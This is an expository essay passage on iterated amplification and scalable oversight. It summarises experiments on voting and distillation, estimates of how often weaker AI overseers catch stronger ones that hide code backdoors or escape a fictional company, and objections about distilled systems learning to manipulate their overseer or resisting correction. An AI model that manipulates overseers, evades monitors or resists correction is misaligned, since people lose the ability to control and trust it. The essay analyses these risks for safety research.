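If each vote is right with probability p and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. This is because swapping the right and wrong votes in any series that the wrong answer wins gives a series that the right answer wins, and the new series is more likely by that factor. If each answer is wrong one time in 1,000, a system without voting would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves. With voting, the chance of completing all the moves correctly is about 35% if the winner needs a lead of two, and 99.9% if it needs a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need just a few more votes per move.

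Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly. Some errors were not independent, though. The first two answers were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding the suspect answers had little effect on the average error rate but reduced the number of shared errors.

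The experiment shows that random slips need not ruin a long chain of work. But people had already divided the puzzle into steps and supplied the strategy, and every step had one right answer that two runs could give in exactly the same form. The system also never trained on its own results, so the experiment tested only amplification, not the full loop. The model rarely made the same mistake twice on one move, so the experiment didn't test whether voting can correct a false belief that the runs share.

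### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tests the full loop on five small computational tasks. In one, the system received a list linking each of 64 numbers to another and had to find where a given number led after up to 64 links.

This task is easy to divide. To find where the number 5 leads after 40 links, one can ask where it leads after 20, and then where that number leads after another 20. At first, the learner answers at random, and the expert can answer only questions about a single link, by looking up the link. The learner copies those answers. The expert can then use the learner to answer questions about two links, and the learner copies those answers too. If the distance doubles each time, six doublings reach 64 links.

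The other tasks were to find the value of a variable after a series of assignments, add up a function over all the inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of a tree. For each task, the researchers trained one neural network to imitate how the expert split up questions and combined the answers. They trained a second, the learner, to answer whole questions, using answers that the imitation expert had put together with the learner's help. The learner never saw the correct answers.

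A system trained by iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of the expert splitting up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This could be a great advantage if the expert is a person. The trained network could also learn a shortcut that dealt with the whole question at once, instead of following the expert's method.

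The results show that the loop can work without an outside score to correct it, even though a learner that trains on answers built from its own earlier answers could easily have reinforced its mistakes. But the expert in these experiments was a short program that always split questions correctly, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. The researchers also started with a set of questions that already included every smaller question the expert would ask. With medical questions, someone would have to work out what those smaller questions were.

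The experiments provide evidence that gains in ability can survive repetition. They provide almost no evidence about whether good intentions do, because none of the tasks gave the learner a reason to deceive anyone.

### Chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one that was working against it. They had language models of different strengths play four games, and measured how an overseer's chance of winning depended on the gap in general ability between it and its opponent. Their measure of general ability was each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

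They then used the results to estimate how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and every step has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a final system rated 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseen system tries to do | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
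|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the answer assigned to it | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while an overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

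Adding an intermediate system can raise the chance of success, but adding more can lower it again. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game, so that an overseer beats an equally able opponent ten times out of eleven. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate system, each of the two steps covers a gap of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate systems, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but the chance that all four succeed falls to 52%.

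If overseers have no such advantage, splitting the gap into smaller steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. A single 400-point step succeeds about 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed only about 6% of the time. So gradual improvement, which ALBA relies on, helps only when oversight is easier than evasion for systems of equal ability.

Whether greater general ability helps the deceiver or the detector more depends on the task. In Mafia, it helped the players looking for the killer more than it helped the killer. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more, though mainly because stronger models were better at writing programs that worked. When a hidden function did work, stronger models were no better at concealing it.

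These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated how a chain would perform, assuming that the trends continue and that failures at different steps are independent. In a real chain, a compromised overseer might help the next system evade oversight. The models were also playing roles, and in Wargames another model decided whether the AI had escaped. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous any real system is. The finding that a chain can be less reliable than a single step applies more generally, because it follows from multiplying the chances of success at each step.

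### Objections to the induction

Yudkowsky doubts that good intentions would survive distillation. A system that imitated a trustworthy person perfectly would be just as trustworthy, but a perfect imitation is very hard to make, and an imperfect one may have lost what made the person trustworthy. An imitation exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for human in a test might do anything that its testers wouldn't notice.

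He also thinks that faithful imitation requires more ability than doing the task well. Building a Go program that could beat a particular master would be less hard than building one whose style scholars couldn't distinguish from his. A system able to imitate people in such detail might already be dangerous, so developers would need to know how to align it before they could use it to align anything else.

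Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said his approach doesn't depend on it. He expects imperfect imitations to make many mistakes, and he aims to ensure that these are the mistakes of a less competent helper rather than one pursuing a different goal. The distinction is reasonable, but his approach then depends on informed oversight to detect a different goal when the learner's output looks normal.

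In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects to the idea of preserving alignment from round to round. A spam filter may be perfectly aligned while it can only sort messages, but might do harm if it could also decide who may send them. Each round of amplification gives the system new tasks and powers, so good behavior in earlier rounds doesn't show that it will behave well now.

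Armstrong also argues that H will lose control even if no system plans it. By the later rounds, H can't understand the problems without summaries written by the AI systems, and a summary can steer a person toward almost any decision without containing anything false. Suppose H asks several copies for plans and stops at the first plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next system to quickly produce plans that H will like. After a few rounds, the system may be extremely good at manipulating H, who has no independent way to detect this.

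Christiano's main answer to such worries is corrigibility. A corrigible system tries to help its user, keeps the user in control, and helps find and correct its own mistakes. He hopes that systems can learn this more easily than everything a person values, and that small errors in it will do less harm. A system that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful would still seek correction, whereas one with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist it. If so, later rounds could repair some errors from earlier ones.

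One commenter on Armstrong's essay who explained this answer warned that the advantage might be an illusion, since corrigibility could be as hard to learn as values. The answer also requires H to be corrigible already. A religious fanatic who wants to impose his faith on the user would pass on that wish instead. Christiano accepted that his use of corrigibility raised many possible concerns, but he didn't see why the inconsistency of people's values, Armstrong's main doubt, was a problem. As a patient, I would want a doctor who asks me what I prefer even if my answers conflict.

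Armstrong is least confident in his objection that anyone who solved all these problems might no longer need amplification. He allows that a few rounds could safely help people with alignment research, even if the loop couldn't continue indefinitely.

Byrnes, who hopes to build approval-directed agents without iterated amplification, pointed out in March 2026 that people sometimes behave like such agents. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and is proud of being honest himself. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him, but he imagines what Hugh would think of the trick and drops the plan. So a capable mind can judge its plans by someone else's standards without trying to manipulate that person. A commenter asked what would correct Alex if the approval he imagines drifted away from what is good.

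Byrnes objects to iterated amplification mainly because he doubts that it can produce very capable systems. He thinks a system can't learn by imitation to keep learning on its own, as a person does over years of work on a new subject, so he expects such systems to matter about as much as search engines do. The recent success of AI systems on open mathematical problems makes it risky to assume a low limit on what AI can do, but it doesn't refute his argument. Developers usually train those systems on problems with checkable answers, while iterated amplification is meant for problems without them.

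### Letting AI systems align their successors

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a version of the loop in which AI systems take over most of H's work. Redwood expects that checking everything AI systems do will become increasingly burdensome for people. At some point, developers may let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, while people keep control of long-term decisions about values.

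The plan depends on what Redwood calls a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI system is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all these respects. The first system doesn't have to be perfect, because each generation corrects some of the faults of the one before. The voting calculation above gives a small example. A system that starts with fewer than one failure in 30,000 becomes more reliable each round, while one that starts with more becomes less reliable.

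Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. Nobody has measured where its edge is. The essay mostly assumes that the first systems aren't secretly working against their developers, and leaves that problem to other methods. This is a large assumption, because a system secretly working against its developers could pass its aims on to every successor.

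Redwood suggests handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be deceptive, and systems about as capable as top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. ALBA instead keeps strengthening the human overseer for as long as possible.

Staying in the basin takes work, and competition may not leave enough time for it. If a developer needs two weeks of extra safety work for every month it spends making its systems more capable, it will fall behind less careful rivals unless it has a lead. Redwood guesses that well-prepared systems would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. Redwood also hopes that cheap AI labour will help safety research more than capability research, because safety research depends more on thinking and less on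 computing power.

Two studies from 2026 give some reason to doubt that hope. AI agents did well when Chen and colleagues gave them a score to improve, but badly when Kirgis and colleagues left them to decide what to test. Neither study measured how much AI speeds up research as a whole. But if AI systems speed up work with a clear score more than work that is hard to judge, they may improve their successors' capabilities faster than they can find out whether those successors are trustworthy.
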